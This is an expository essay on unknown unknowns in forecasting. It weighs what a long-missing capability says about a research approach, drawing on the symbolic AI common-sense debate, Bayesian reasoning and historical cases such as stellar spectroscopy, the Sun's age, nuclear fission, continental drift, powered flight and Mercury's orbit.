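# Unknown unknowns in technological forecasting, and what a missing capability says about a research approach

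## What are unknown unknowns, and what do they have to do with a missing capability?

An unknown unknown is a possibility that a forecaster has not thought of. In technology, it may be a discovery that makes a hard problem easy, or an obstacle that stops a project everyone expected to work. Unknown unknowns come up whenever people argue about research that has gone on for a long time without producing the capability it aimed for. Critics take the missing capability as a sign that the research cannot succeed. Defenders answer that it may need an idea nobody has had yet, and that nobody can say when that idea will come.

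People have argued for half a century about what a missing capability shows about an approach to artificial intelligence, and critics of large language models (neural networks trained first to predict text) now make the argument about a new set of missing abilities. The argument is easier to see in an older case. In 1958 John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, proposed giving computers common sense by writing down everyday knowledge in mathematical logic and having a program draw conclusions from it. By 1986 no program had common sense, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart thought that programs built this way might never have it.

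A children's story illustrates the common sense that symbolic AI lacked. Janet wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday, but Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and "will make you take it back". Any four-year-old knows that "it" is the new kite, although the grammar points to the one Jack already owns. According to the notes of a lecture by Dreyfus (1998), *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, a programmer might try adding the rule that people do not want two of the same thing. That rule is false for dollar bills, marbles and cookies, and these exceptions have their own exceptions, since a person can own too many marbles. Marvin Minsky of MIT once expected about 100,000 facts to be enough for common sense. A generation later, according to the notes, he thought AI was the hardest problem science had ever taken on.

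The Dreyfuses suggested that there might be no theory of common-sense physics to find. A child plays with liquids and solids for years and perhaps acquires a stock of typical cases and practised responses that no set of principles could condense. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, agreed that the problem was unsolved but said that this did not prove it unsolvable. Researchers had formulated the problem in the 1950s, but the idea of formalised non-monotonic reasoning came only in the late 1970s. Such reasoning lets a program conclude by default that a bird can fly, then withdraw the conclusion when it learns that the bird is a penguin. Since this important idea had taken some twenty years to arrive, another might still be found.

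That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that thirty years settle the matter. But McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, still called common sense the area in which AI was farthest from human level, and still said that it needed more new ideas. The reply works equally well for as long as the problem stays open, as it did in 1986 and 2007, so it cannot by itself show whether the research is slow or stuck.

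In a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, Dreyfus conceded that "merely cataloguing the failures of AI" does not prove intelligent machines impossible. His argument was that common sense is a skill people acquire by dealing with the world, and that it may be impossible to translate a skill into explicit facts. McCarthy attributes to "various people," whom he does not name, the cruder argument that AI must be impossible because it has not reached human level by now.

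### Rumsfeld's briefing

The phrase "unknown unknowns" became famous through a similar dispute about what a lack of evidence shows. On 12 February 2002, a reporter asked US Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried or was willing to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld recalls in his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, that the reporter mentioned reports pointing to the absence of a direct link. He answered that "reports that say something hasn't happened" always interested him, and then divided knowledge into three kinds: things we know we know; known unknowns, the gaps we are aware of; and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know".

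In his memoir, Donald Rumsfeld gives the exact extent of Iran's nuclear weapons programme as an example of a known unknown, a gap that someone can try to fill by asking the right questions. With an unknown unknown, nobody knows what to ask because nobody knows the gap exists.

American defence contractors were using the distinction in the 1960s, decades before Rumsfeld did, and shortened "unknown unknowns" to "unk-unks". In 1968 an army general, William Bunker, said that the technical problems of a complex weapon include both known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Rumsfeld says he picked up a variant of the distinction from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when they sat on a commission on ballistic missiles in the late 1990s. He writes that some intelligence briefers who had no information about a possible activity inferred that it had not happened and would not. Some foreign missile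 programmes later turned out to be more advanced than the analysts had thought. One of his office memos, published in *Harper's* as *Evidence of Absence* (Rumsfeld, 2011), lists the three categories on one line and, on the next, the maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

The briefers' mistake is similar to the critic's, because both treat a gap in the record as a finding. But Rumsfeld's remark has the same weakness as McCarthy's. It would have applied equally well whether Iraq had a well-hidden link to terrorists or no link at all, so it gave his listeners a reason to be less certain but not to favor either conclusion.

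His own example of a true unknown unknown is the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the hijackers knew what they were planning. "Unknown unknown" describes what a particular forecaster is aware of, and one person can be planning an event that another can't imagine. Likewise, a technical idea may be recorded in one laboratory's notebooks while forecasters elsewhere have never thought of it.

### Risk, ambiguity and unawareness

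Drawing a ball from an urn illustrates how unknown unknowns differ from less deep kinds of uncertainty. If the urn holds 30 red balls and 70 black ones, the chance of drawing red is 30%. This is *risk*, because the possibilities and their probabilities are both known. If the balls are all red or black but the proportion is unknown, the possibilities are known but their probabilities are unclear, which is *ambiguity*. Now suppose the urn also contains a wasp, and the possibility hasn't occurred to the person reaching in. That person's state is *unawareness*, and the wasp is an unknown unknown, which they would still leave out of their calculation however carefully they estimated the ratio of red to black.

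A recognised open question is a known unknown. We may not know how many of the balls are red, but anyone can state the question, list the possible answers and start sampling. From the 1950s on, everybody in the field knew that common sense in machines was an unsolved problem, but nobody could list the ideas that might solve it, so this known unknown contained unknown unknowns. Most long-standing research problems are probably like this.

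Sinclair-Desgagné (2023), in *Mining for Unknown Unknowns*, defines unknown unknowns as relevant future contingencies that nobody can describe beforehand, and adds that they do not fit into standard risk analysis. He also shows that some are easier to anticipate than others. His example is a table with three known objects as rows and three known attributes as columns, where a cross marks each attribute an object has. The table has five crosses and four blanks. A discovery then adds two objects, one attribute and six crosses. One of the new crosses connects an old object with an old attribute, so it must fall on one of the four blanks, all of which a forecaster could have inspected in advance. The other five involve a row or column that did not exist in the old table.

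He proves the general version, that any new link among familiar items lies in the "negative" of the existing table, and turns it into a search procedure, though he admits that nobody yet knows whether it would be fruitful in practice. The split is useful for the argument about missing capabilities because when a defender says "the missing idea may not have been found", the idea could be an untried combination of familiar items, which people can look for, or it could need a concept that has no name yet.

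### Three questions that people run together

An *approach* is a line of research defined by its core methods and assumptions. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two that have competed in AI since the early 1950s. One used computers to manipulate symbols that represent the world, and the other used them to model the brain. A *shortfall* is something an approach is meant to achieve but has not achieved so far, such as understanding the story of the kite.

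The boundaries of an approach are less clear than the definition suggests. McCarthy allowed in 1986 that intelligence might require processes other than logical inference, and said he had mentioned this possibility in 1958, with logic controlling those processes. If such a process had been found and had solved the problem, he could have counted it as a success for his own approach. So a defender who appeals to an undiscovered idea should say whether it would complete the approach or replace it, because the appeal helps the approach only if the idea would complete it.

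Three separate questions are in play when someone points to a shortfall:

1. Will anyone reach the goal by a given date?
2. Will this approach reach it?
3. Should anyone work on this approach?

The best-known official assessment of early AI shows how easily they are confused. Britain's Science Research Council, facing a growing number of grant applications, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to survey the field. The council was interested in the third question. Lighthill wrote *Artificial Intelligence* (1972) as an outsider, after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He found that most workers in the field admitted to disappointment with progress in the twenty-five years since a 1947 article by Alan Turing. He saw respectable achievements in automation and in computer models of the nervous system, but the work meant to bridge the two, which he called building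 robots, had gone worst. The government then used his report as the basis for ending support for AI research at most British universities.

Lighthill was disappointed that chess programs had only reached the level of an experienced amateur. McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that he did not see how to set a date by which the problem must be solved for the whole field not to count as a disappointment. He has a point, since nothing about a problem determines when it should be solved. But researchers sometimes set deadlines themselves by making predictions, and McCarthy admitted that some inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions that failed. A failed prediction is better evidence about an approach than the passing of years, because it shows that the people who understood the approach best were wrong about what it could do.

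Chess shows how the three questions can be separated. McCarthy expected programs to reach master level eventually, and he bet £250 that they would play better than an experienced amateur by 1978. On the second question, he doubted the dominant approach, which searched through trees of possible moves. He thought that master-level play would take more than better searching, and that programs would have to recognise the patterns that human players think in. By 2007 he reported that programs played at grandmaster level, using large amounts of computation in place of understanding. The shortfall he had identified was real, and in his view it remained, but programs turned out not to need that capability to reach the goal.

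The success also didn't change his mind about what was worth working on. He wanted chess to teach researchers how thinking works, much as the fruit fly had taught geneticists about inheritance. He complained that competition had taken over instead, as if geneticists after 1910 had spent their time breeding flies for races. He thought the winning approach made poor use of a scientific opportunity, and he would have pursued the one that had not delivered.

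The probability that a particular approach reaches a goal by 2040 cannot be higher than the probability that anyone reaches it by then, because the approach's success would count as reaching the goal. It can be much lower, so someone can consistently give the goal 60% and the approach 5%. Whether an approach with a 5% chance is worth funding also depends on the costs and the stakes.

### The arithmetic of "not yet"

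Forecasters have a few standard tools for turning a record of success and failure into a probability. All the numbers that follow are invented.

A *base rate* is how often something has happened in a set of comparable cases. Suppose a historian lists 40 hard research problems and finds that researchers solved 10 of them within thirty years. The base rate is 10 ÷ 40 = 25%.

The set of comparable cases, here the list of 40, is the *reference class*. If 16 of the 40 problems come from computing and researchers solved 8 of those in time, the narrower class gives 8 ÷ 16 = 50%. A new computing problem belongs to both classes, and we can't tell from the division which one to use.

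For a problem that is already thirty years old, the right figure is the *hazard rate*, the chance that an event happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet. If researchers solved 6 of the 30 remaining problems during the fourth decade, the hazard rate for that decade was 6 ÷ 30 = 20%. Dividing by all 40 would wrongly include the 10 that had already been solved.

*Bayes' rule* says how far an observation should move an opinion. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival:

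posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds after an observation (the posterior odds) are the odds before it (the prior odds) multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the first hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose the first hypothesis is that an approach can never reach its goal, the rival is that it can, and the two start at even odds. The observation is thirty years without success. A hopeless approach is certain to produce that result. Suppose a workable approach to a problem this hard would produce it 60% of the time. Then the posterior odds are 1 × (1 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 1.67, and the probability that the approach is hopeless rises from 50% to about 63%.

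If the chance that a workable approach would still have delivered nothing after thirty years is 5% rather than 60%, those same thirty years raise the probability that the approach is unworkable to about 95%. Much of the disagreement over common sense is about how high that chance is. McCarthy's story about non-monotonic reasoning was in effect an argument for setting it high, because sound research programmes often wait decades for an idea. Dreyfus's claim that common sense is a skill affects the prior odds instead, since it would be a reason for doubt even on the first day of the research. Strictly, the maxim in Rumsfeld's memo is too strong for either argument to support, because thirty years without the capability are some evidence against the approach unless a workable one had no chance of delivering in that time.

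The 60% is hard to estimate. To judge how often a workable approach would still lack the capability, a forecaster has to consider the ways it might work, and some of those depend on ideas nobody has had yet. Statisticians and philosophers allow for these with a catch-all hypothesis, which is that the truth is something not on their list. But it is hard to say how probable any observation would be if that hypothesis were true.

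## Which mysteries and supposed impossibilities were later resolved, and what had been missing?

The history of science gives some idea of what a catch-all hypothesis can contain. In the six cases below, well-informed people either ruled something out or could not explain what they saw. All six now have answers, and in some of them most of the ingredients of the answer had already been published while experts were still calling the thing impossible.

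### The chemistry of the stars

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte argued in *Cours de philosophie positive* that astronomers could learn the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of heavenly bodies, but not their chemistry. He reasoned that sight is the only sense that reaches the stars, so we cannot answer any question about them that does not come down to looking. *Comte's Bad Prediction*, from the American Institute of Physics, translates his conclusion as "we shall never be able by any means to study their chemical composition".

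He was a careful pessimist. In 1835, when astronomers did not yet know the distance to any star, he expected them to work out some of these distances before long. He also warned that anyone who tries to draw the exact limits of knowledge will almost inevitably put them too near or too far. His rule was to count a question as answerable if it plainly depends on visual observation, and to give it up if it plainly needs some other kind of access. Where neither was clear, he advised suspending judgement, which he thought people did far too rarely.

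Comte concluded that we could never learn the chemistry of stars, when he should have suspended judgement. Each element, as a hot gas, emits light at its own set of wavelengths, and it absorbs the same wavelengths from light that passes through it. A prism spreads starlight out so that the absorbed wavelengths show up as dark lines, which a chemist can match against flames in the laboratory. Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen worked this out around 1859, and astronomers were soon identifying the elements in stars. UNLV's *Auguste Comte*, a page for astronomy students, points out that spectroscopy is itself a kind of visual observation. The discovery therefore disproved Comte's conclusion without contradicting his premise that we can study stars only by sight.

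Chemists had known since the eighteenth century that different salts colour a flame differently, and by 1815 Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in the Sun's spectrum. In 1835 nobody could show that the flame colours and the lines were related. Someone might still have thought to look for a link between light and chemical composition, because both were familiar, and such a link is the sort of blank cell that a patient searcher would have found in Sinclair-Desgagné's table.

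### Energy from the atom

In 1862 the Glasgow physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, asked how long the Sun could have been shining. Ordinary burning would have used it up within thousands of years. The best heat source he knew was gravity. If smaller bodies had fallen together to form the Sun, their collisions would have heated it, and it would have been cooling ever since. He estimated the original store of heat at ten million times what the Sun now gives off in a year, or possibly fifty or a hundred million times, because the Sun is denser towards its centre. In *Popular Lectures and Addresses*, Thomson concluded that the Sun had most probably not lit the Earth for 100 million years, and almost certainly not for 500 million. According to *Thermodynamics and Sources of Solar Heat, 1846–1862*, his target was Charles Darwin, who needed a long time for natural selection and had calculated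 an age of 300 million years for the Weald, a region of south-east England.

Thomson's paper ends by saying that people could not go on enjoying sunlight for many million years longer unless "sources now unknown to us are prepared in the ...". He applied this famous exception only to the future, though an unknown source that could keep the Sun going for longer might just as well have been at work already.

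The Sun's heat comes from nuclear fusion, which was unknown when Thomson estimated the Sun's age. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, and physicists soon learned that atoms contain far more energy than any chemical reaction releases. Radioactive decay does not heat the Sun, which consists mostly of hydrogen and helium. In 1920 Arthur Eddington suggested that the Sun was turning hydrogen into helium. A helium atom weighs about 0.7% less than the four hydrogen atoms that form it, and the lost mass becomes energy. Hans Bethe worked out the main reactions by 1939. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old, nine times the age that Thomson had thought almost certainly too high.

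Nobody in 1862 could have described nuclear fusion. As MacTutor's *Kelvin on the sun* points out, no correct theory was possible before physicists knew the structure of the atom. Thomson could still have treated Darwin's figure as some evidence of an unknown heat source. The figure was rough, so he had reason to trust his physics more, but he used the conflict only as evidence against Darwin's figure.

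He also had trouble recognising the new source when others found it. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in the journal *Nature*, Kelvin was ready in 1904 to accept that radium atoms change into other atoms, but by 1907 he found the evidence unsatisfactory. When the physicist Oliver Lodge suggested that reading the evidence would change his mind, Kelvin replied that he had read Ernest Rutherford's book *Radioactivity* and remained unconvinced.

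Rutherford, who had by then discovered the atomic nucleus, made the next mistake himself. On 11 September 1933, at a meeting in Leicester, he reviewed 25 years of work on splitting and transforming atoms. *Atomic Transmutation* reports that he warned anyone hoping to get power this way that the idea was "the merest moonshine". Reports of his words differ on whether he meant only the present. In one well-known version he speaks only of present means and present knowledge, and that claim was correct. In the version his biographer A. S. Eve printed in 1939, he says of commercial atomic energy, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so".

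His grounds were good but incomplete. Physicists were splitting light nuclei by firing protons at them. Nuclei repel protons, and most protons miss, so the apparatus used far more energy than the few hits released. A neutron has no electric charge, so it can enter a nucleus without being repelled. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before, and the same *Nature* report predicts that it will be a very powerful research tool.

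Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just left Germany, read about the speech in a London newspaper. In his recollections, *England 1933*, he describes thinking about it as he crossed a street near the British Museum. He realized that if some element gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump would sustain a chain reaction, because each split would set off two more. Popular accounts date the idea to 12 September, the day after the speech, but Restricted Data, a blog on the history of nuclear weapons, notes that the timing is disputed.

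Szilard knew what the element had to do but not which element did it. He first suspected beryllium, misled by an incorrect published value for the mass of helium. He thought £2,000 would pay for a search through all 92 elements, but he could not interest other physicists.

Most of the nuclear chain reaction patent that Leo Szilard filed in 1934 describes a device that would not have worked, according to Restricted Data. One scheme passes neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium and relies on pairs of neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed. Another, in which beryllium gives out two neutrons for each one it absorbs, takes in more energy than it releases. A sensible reader in 1934 could have dismissed the patent. The American Nuclear Society, in *Anniversary*, makes Szilard sound more prescient than he was by writing that his concept worked the first time anyone tried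 it, on 2 December 1942.

At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium breaks apart when neutrons strike it, and within months others showed that it gives out extra neutrons when it splits. Szilard had been thinking about what to do with such an element for five years. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it, so existing equipment could have revealed the missing fact for most of that time.

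### Continents that move

Geologists had usually explained mountains as wrinkles that formed in the Earth's crust as the planet cooled and shrank. Heat from radioactive rocks made that hard to believe. In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that today's continents were once a single landmass that broke up and drifted apart, and he assembled evidence for this from several sciences.

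Wegener was much less sure what moved the continents. *Drift Mechanisms in the 1920s* describes how he inferred the direction of drift from the positions of mountain ranges. The Rockies and Andes lie along the western edges of their continents, and the Alps and Himalayas along the edges facing the equator. If mountains pile up at the front of a moving continent, then the continents have moved west and towards the equator. To explain movement in those directions, Wegener suggested the pull of the tides and the effect of the Earth's rotation, but both forces are far too weak. He admitted in 1929 that the cause was still unexplained, writing that "The Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared" (quoted in Today in Science History).

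The textbook account is that geologists rejected continental drift because it had no mechanism. Discover's *Continental Drift* reports that one American critic called the theory "utter, damned rot", but that many of the objections at a 1926 conference in New York were valid, especially those to the proposed forces.

The historian Naomi Oreskes thinks the textbook story is wrong. In *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, she argues that American geologists rejected the theory because it clashed with their ideas of how to do geology properly, and notes that their European colleagues were receptive much earlier. The Americans were also dissatisfied with existing theories of mountain-building. In *Plate tectonics* (2011), Oreskes quotes the geologist Reginald Daly complaining in 1921 of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building". The importance of the New York conference is also open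 to question. *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that Americans had discussed drift extensively before the conference and that the papers against Wegener were not strong enough to justify rejecting the theory.

The dates support Oreskes. Around 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes published a mechanism very like the modern one, in which radioactive heat keeps the rock beneath the crust slowly circulating and the currents carry the continents along. Most American geologists still rejected drift. They changed their minds in the 1960s, after ships towing magnetic instruments found matching stripes of magnetised rock on either side of the ridges in the ocean floor, a sign that new crust forms at the ridge and moves outwards. Holmes's mechanism had not been enough to persuade most of them without this evidence from the sea bed.

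### Flying machines

In 1901 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote that astronomers could identify the gases in a distant star as readily as a chemist analyses an ordinary substance. He knew that philosophers had embarrassed themselves by calling things impossible, but he still thought that a machine able to carry even one person through the air at will would require "the discovery of some new metal or some new force".

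Newcomb's main argument in *Is the Airship Coming?* is that flying machines have more trouble supporting their own weight as they get larger. Weight grows with the cube of length and wing area with the square, so a machine built at twice the scale weighs 2³ = 8 times as much but has only 2² = 4 times the wing area. Newcomb concluded that the first successful flyer would be a watchmaker's work and carry nothing heavier than an insect.

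The geometry is correct but leaves out speed. The lift from a wing grows with its area and with the square of its speed through the air. To support twice the weight on each square metre, the larger machine must fly √2 ≈ 1.4 times as fast. Flying faster takes an engine with more power for its weight, which does limit the machine's size, but that limit is far above the size of an insect.

He also wrongly looked to materials for the answer. He wanted a metal so light and stiff that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would hold its shape like a board and weigh no more than a ton. A sheet that size has a volume of 20 × 20 × 0.001 = 0.4 cubic metres, so in aluminium, which was already on sale, it would weigh about 1.1 tons. But it would be far too floppy to hold its shape. The Wright brothers didn't need a stiffer sheet, because they stretched cloth over a wooden frame and braced it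 with wire.

In October 1903 Newcomb raised another difficulty, which was how an aeroplane that stays up by its speed could ever stop. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) quotes him: "Once he stops he falls a dead mass". He did not think any inventor had found a workable answer, even on paper. The Wrights flew eight weeks later, and people had already been landing gliders for years. *Chanute Experiments*, the engineer Octave Chanute's account of his tests in the 1890s, mentions that the pilot needed only small movements to keep his balance "except when alighting".

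There was also evidence from Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, who had flown an unmanned steam-driven model weighing more than ten kilograms in 1896. The following year he announced in *McClure's*, which later published Newcomb's article, that he had shown "the practicability of mechanical flight" (reprinted in Library of America's *Into the Blue*, 2013). Newcomb's article does not mention him. The remaining problems were hard engineering, above all building a light enough petrol engine and controlling the machine in the air, and the Wrights solved them without any new force.

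### Two planets out of place

In July 1878 Newcomb had travelled to Wyoming to look for a planet that does not exist. The search grew out of an earlier success, the discovery of Neptune. Uranus was straying from the orbit predicted by Newton's law of gravity, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course. He published the position in June 1846, as Astronomy's *March 11, 1811* (2026) recounts. His French colleagues showed little interest, so he wrote to Johann Galle in Berlin. Galle received the letter on 23 September and found Neptune that night, within a degree of the predicted position.

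Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun moves slowly round its orbit. In 1859 he announced that the pull of the other planets accounted for 527 arcseconds of this movement per century, but that another 38 arcseconds, about a hundredth of a degree, were unexplained. Later measurements put the unexplained part at 43 arcseconds. Ridpath (2016), in *From the Editor*, introduces William Sheehan and Tony Misch's history of what followed.

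Le Verrier tried the explanation that had worked before, unseen mass, this time between Mercury and the Sun. At first he thought a ring of small bodies was more likely than a single planet. A single planet would have to be about as massive as Mercury and would shine more brightly, so astronomers should already have noticed it during eclipses. Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote that he had seen a small dark spot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier visited him, questioned him, and returned to Paris convinced. He calculated an orbit for the planet and named it Vulcan.

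Astronomers looked for Vulcan at eclipses in 1860, 1868 and 1869 without success. At a later eclipse in Wyoming, according to Sheehan and Misch, James Craig Watson saw two reddish stars near the darkened Sun that he thought he did not recognise, and ran to Newcomb for confirmation. Newcomb was measuring another star, which proved to be an ordinary one. By the time Watson got back to his telescope the eclipse was over, and nobody has found Vulcan since.

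Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit. He had told a friend at Christmas 1907 that he hoped to do so, according to the University of Seville's *Einstein and the perihelion of Mercury*, and *The anomaly hunters* dates his success to a lecture in Berlin on 18 November 1915. In his general theory of relativity, gravity close to the Sun differs slightly from what Newton's law predicts, and the difference accounts for the missing 43 arcseconds without a new planet.

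Anyone in 1859 could have listed two explanations for Mercury's unexpected orbit, an unseen body or a fault in the law of gravity, and the discovery of Neptune made the first seem much more likely. Each failed search for the body should have made the second more plausible. But someone who suspected the law was wrong would still not have known how to replace it. Einstein's theory describes gravity as a curvature of space and time, an idea that an astronomer of the 1850s could not have listed.

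### What had been missing

The table sorts the cases by the main thing that people lacked. Uranus and Mercury have separate rows because their solutions were so different.

| Case | Main thing missing | What else it took | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry of stars | An instrument, the spectroscope used as a chemical test | The fact that each element has its own lines | About 24 years from Comte's claim |
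| Age of the Sun | A fact, that nuclei can fuse and release energy | A theory of the nucleus | 77 years from Thomson's limit to Bethe |
| Atomic power | A fact, that uranium splits and gives out neutrons | Engineering on a huge scale | 9 years from Rutherford's speech |
| Moving continents | A mechanism, in the usual account | Instruments that could survey the sea bed | About 50 years from Wegener's proposal |
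| Powered flight | Engineering | Little new science | 2 years from Newcomb's article |
| Orbit of Uranus | A fact, the existence of Neptune | Nothing that astronomers lacked | 3 months from prediction to sighting |
| Orbit of Mercury | A new theory of gravity | New ideas about space and time | 56 years from Le Verrier's announcement |

There are too few cases, and the waits vary too much, for an average to be meaningful. These cases are also famous because they were resolved, which limits what we can learn from them about problems that are still open. They do show that even people who believed in a solution were usually wrong about what it would be. Newcomb expected a metal, Szilard expected beryllium, and Le Verrier expected a planet.

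These cases also show that a missing idea can either complete an approach or replace it. The discovery of fission completed Szilard's scheme by showing that uranium had the properties he needed. Geologists kept Wegener's central claim about continental drift but dropped the forces he had proposed. Newtonian astronomers had explained Uranus's discrepancy by adding a planet, and they could reasonably hope to do the same for Mercury, but there the missing idea replaced Newton's theory. The same expert worked on Uranus in the 1840s and Mercury in 1859, and he applied the same method to the same kind of discrepancy. He could not have told from the size or persistence of Mercury's discrepancy that it would be resolved differently.

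Comte, Thomson, Newcomb and Rutherford all argued by elimination, going through the ways they knew of doing something and finding that none would work. Such an argument covers only the methods considered, however careful the calculation behind each one. Newcomb's own article includes a problem that was settled by proof instead. Mathematicians had tried for thousands of years to construct a square equal in area to a given circle, and in the nineteenth century they proved that nobody can do it with ruler and compass. That proof rules out every possible construction, including those no one has thought of, and none of the four men had a comparable proof for his own claim.

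### Clarke's two failures

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke argued that forecasters who wrongly call something impossible go wrong in two ways. In a *failure of nerve*, they have the relevant facts but refuse to accept what follows from them. In a *failure of imagination*, they reason well from the facts they have but do not allow for vital ones that are still undiscovered.

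Newcomb was Clarke's example of lost nerve. In the chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), Clarke writes, "All the basic facts of aeronautics were available", and names Chanute among the people who had supplied them.

One way to test the distinction is to see whether each claim becomes true when you add the words "by any means now known". Rutherford's does, since in 1933 nobody knew of a reaction that would yield useful power. Comte's does too, because no astronomer in 1835 had a method for finding out what a star was made of. Thomson's limit on the age of the Sun becomes roughly right, given the heat sources he knew. All three count as failures of imagination, though Thomson's only partly, because he allowed for the future discovery of unknown sources.

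Newcomb's claim was false even though he limited it to what was already known. *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, in Scientific American, quotes him as saying that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machines, and known forms of force" could make a practicable machine for flying long distances. The aeroplanes that proved him wrong were made of wood, cloth, wire and petrol engines. Clarke was right to class this as a failure of nerve, although "nerve" is an odd word for the fault, since Newcomb did his sums and published an unpopular answer. He left speed out of one calculation and gave too little attention to people who were already getting things to fly.

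Kelvin's doubts about radium in 1907 also look like a failure of nerve, since by then he had read the evidence. He therefore made both of Clarke's mistakes on what turned out to be one subject. Wegener's critics are harder to classify. If they rejected continental drift because no known force could move a continent, they were right about the forces known in 1926, and theirs was a failure of imagination. If Oreskes is right, they had good evidence but disliked the kind of theory it supported, which is closer to a failure of nerve.

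Le Verrier fits neither of Clarke's descriptions. He had the nerve to predict a new planet twice, correctly with Neptune and wrongly with Vulcan. Clarke was writing about people who say that something cannot be done, and his categories don't cover someone who trusts an established method in a case where it fails.

The scheme is also much easier to apply in hindsight. A forecaster can look for a failure of nerve in advance by checking whether anyone has already done the supposedly impossible part, as glider pilots had with landing, but there is no similar check for undiscovered facts. We can call Rutherford's mistake a failure of imagination only because we now know about uranium.

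Clarke's first law holds that an eminent but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says it is impossible. Newcomb was 66 when he wrote about airships, and Rutherford was 62 when he spoke in Leicester. But Comte and Thomson were both 37 when they made their claims, so they count as elderly only by Clarke's joking definition, which sets the threshold for physicists at thirty.

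A better objection comes from another passage in Newcomb's article. Some years earlier, Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to try to make rain by setting off explosives in the sky. The public ridiculed scientists who called the plan absurd. Newcomb rightly sided with the scientists, comparing the plan to raising the tide in New York harbour with dynamite whenever a large ship had to leave. Isaac Asimov later proposed an amendment to Clarke's law that fits the episode. It says that when the public takes up an idea with great enthusiasm and elderly scientists still reject it, the scientists are probably right.

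## Does that record show that today's unsolved problems will be solved?

Many people draw a general lesson from cases like the chemistry of the stars and the orbit of Mercury. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Things that once seemed beyond explanation have repeatedly turned out to have ordinary explanations.
2. Today's mysteries resemble those earlier ones in the ways that matter.
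3. So we will probably explain today's mysteries too.

This argument is inductive, so its conclusion could be false even if both premises are true. Its strength depends on how fair the sample of cases behind the first premise is, and on which resemblances matter for the second.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, gave a well-known version in *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* (2007). His main example is vitalism, the theory that a special force makes living matter behave differently from dead matter. Kelvin was among those who accepted it. The vital force felt like an explanation but didn't help people predict what a living thing would do, and biochemists later did without it. Yudkowsky thinks the vitalists had mistaken their own ignorance for a property of life. "Ignorance exists in the map, not in the territory," he writes, so a phenomenon can be mysterious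 to somebody but never in itself.

His point is that something scientists will explain in fifty years can feel just as baffling today as something they will never explain. If so, the bafflement has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's opinion. That removes a bad reason for pessimism, but any reason for optimism still has to come from the record. His argument is also about explaining things, which is different from building them. For example, Bethe explained in 1939 how the Sun shines, but nobody has yet built a commercial fusion power station.

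The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the second premise for at least one mystery. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), he argues that vitalists doubted whether physical mechanisms could do what living things do, such as grow and reproduce, and biologists answered them by finding the mechanisms. With consciousness, he says, we could explain everything the brain does and still ask why any of it comes with experience. Philosophers have long disputed whether he is right, but he challenges the right premise, because success in explaining how things work is weak evidence that we can answer a different kind of question.

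### Survivors, dates and promises

The evidence for the first premise comes from cases people chose because they were solved. Suppose scientists in 1850 faced 100 mysteries and their successors have solved 20. A book about those 20 would read the same if there had been only 25 mysteries to begin with, so its readers can't tell a success rate of 20% from one of 80%. This is survivorship bias, and every collection of famous solved problems has it.

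The record is also biased in the other direction. A conjecture that somebody proves within a month rarely becomes famous, so lists of great unsolved problems leave out many of the easy successes.

The record of solved problems also includes some that people resolved by showing that the goal was out of reach. Mathematicians proved that nobody can square the circle, and physicists don't expect to see a perpetual motion machine because they understand such machines very well.

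Even a problem that researchers will certainly solve may take centuries and need methods that don't exist yet. Pierre de Fermat stated his Last Theorem around 1637, and Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994 using elliptic curves and modular forms. An optimist in 1700 who believed the theorem had a proof would have been right, but would have wasted money by funding almost any method then available. A defender of the induction can accept all this, since the argument doesn't specify a date or a method. But that means the induction is relevant only to whether anyone will ever solve the problem, which is rarely what people are arguing about.

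Karl Popper made a harsher complaint in *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), which he wrote with the neuroscientist John Eccles. He called the belief that brain research will eventually explain the mind in purely physical terms *promissory materialism*. He thought people who held it were making a prophecy about future science instead of answering the objections to materialism. Physical scientists have often kept such promises, which gives some reason to believe this one and is a fair reply to the charge of baseless prophecy. But their record doesn't justify using the promise to dismiss a current argument, and a believer in immaterial minds could make the same kind of promise.

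### Lists drawn up in advance

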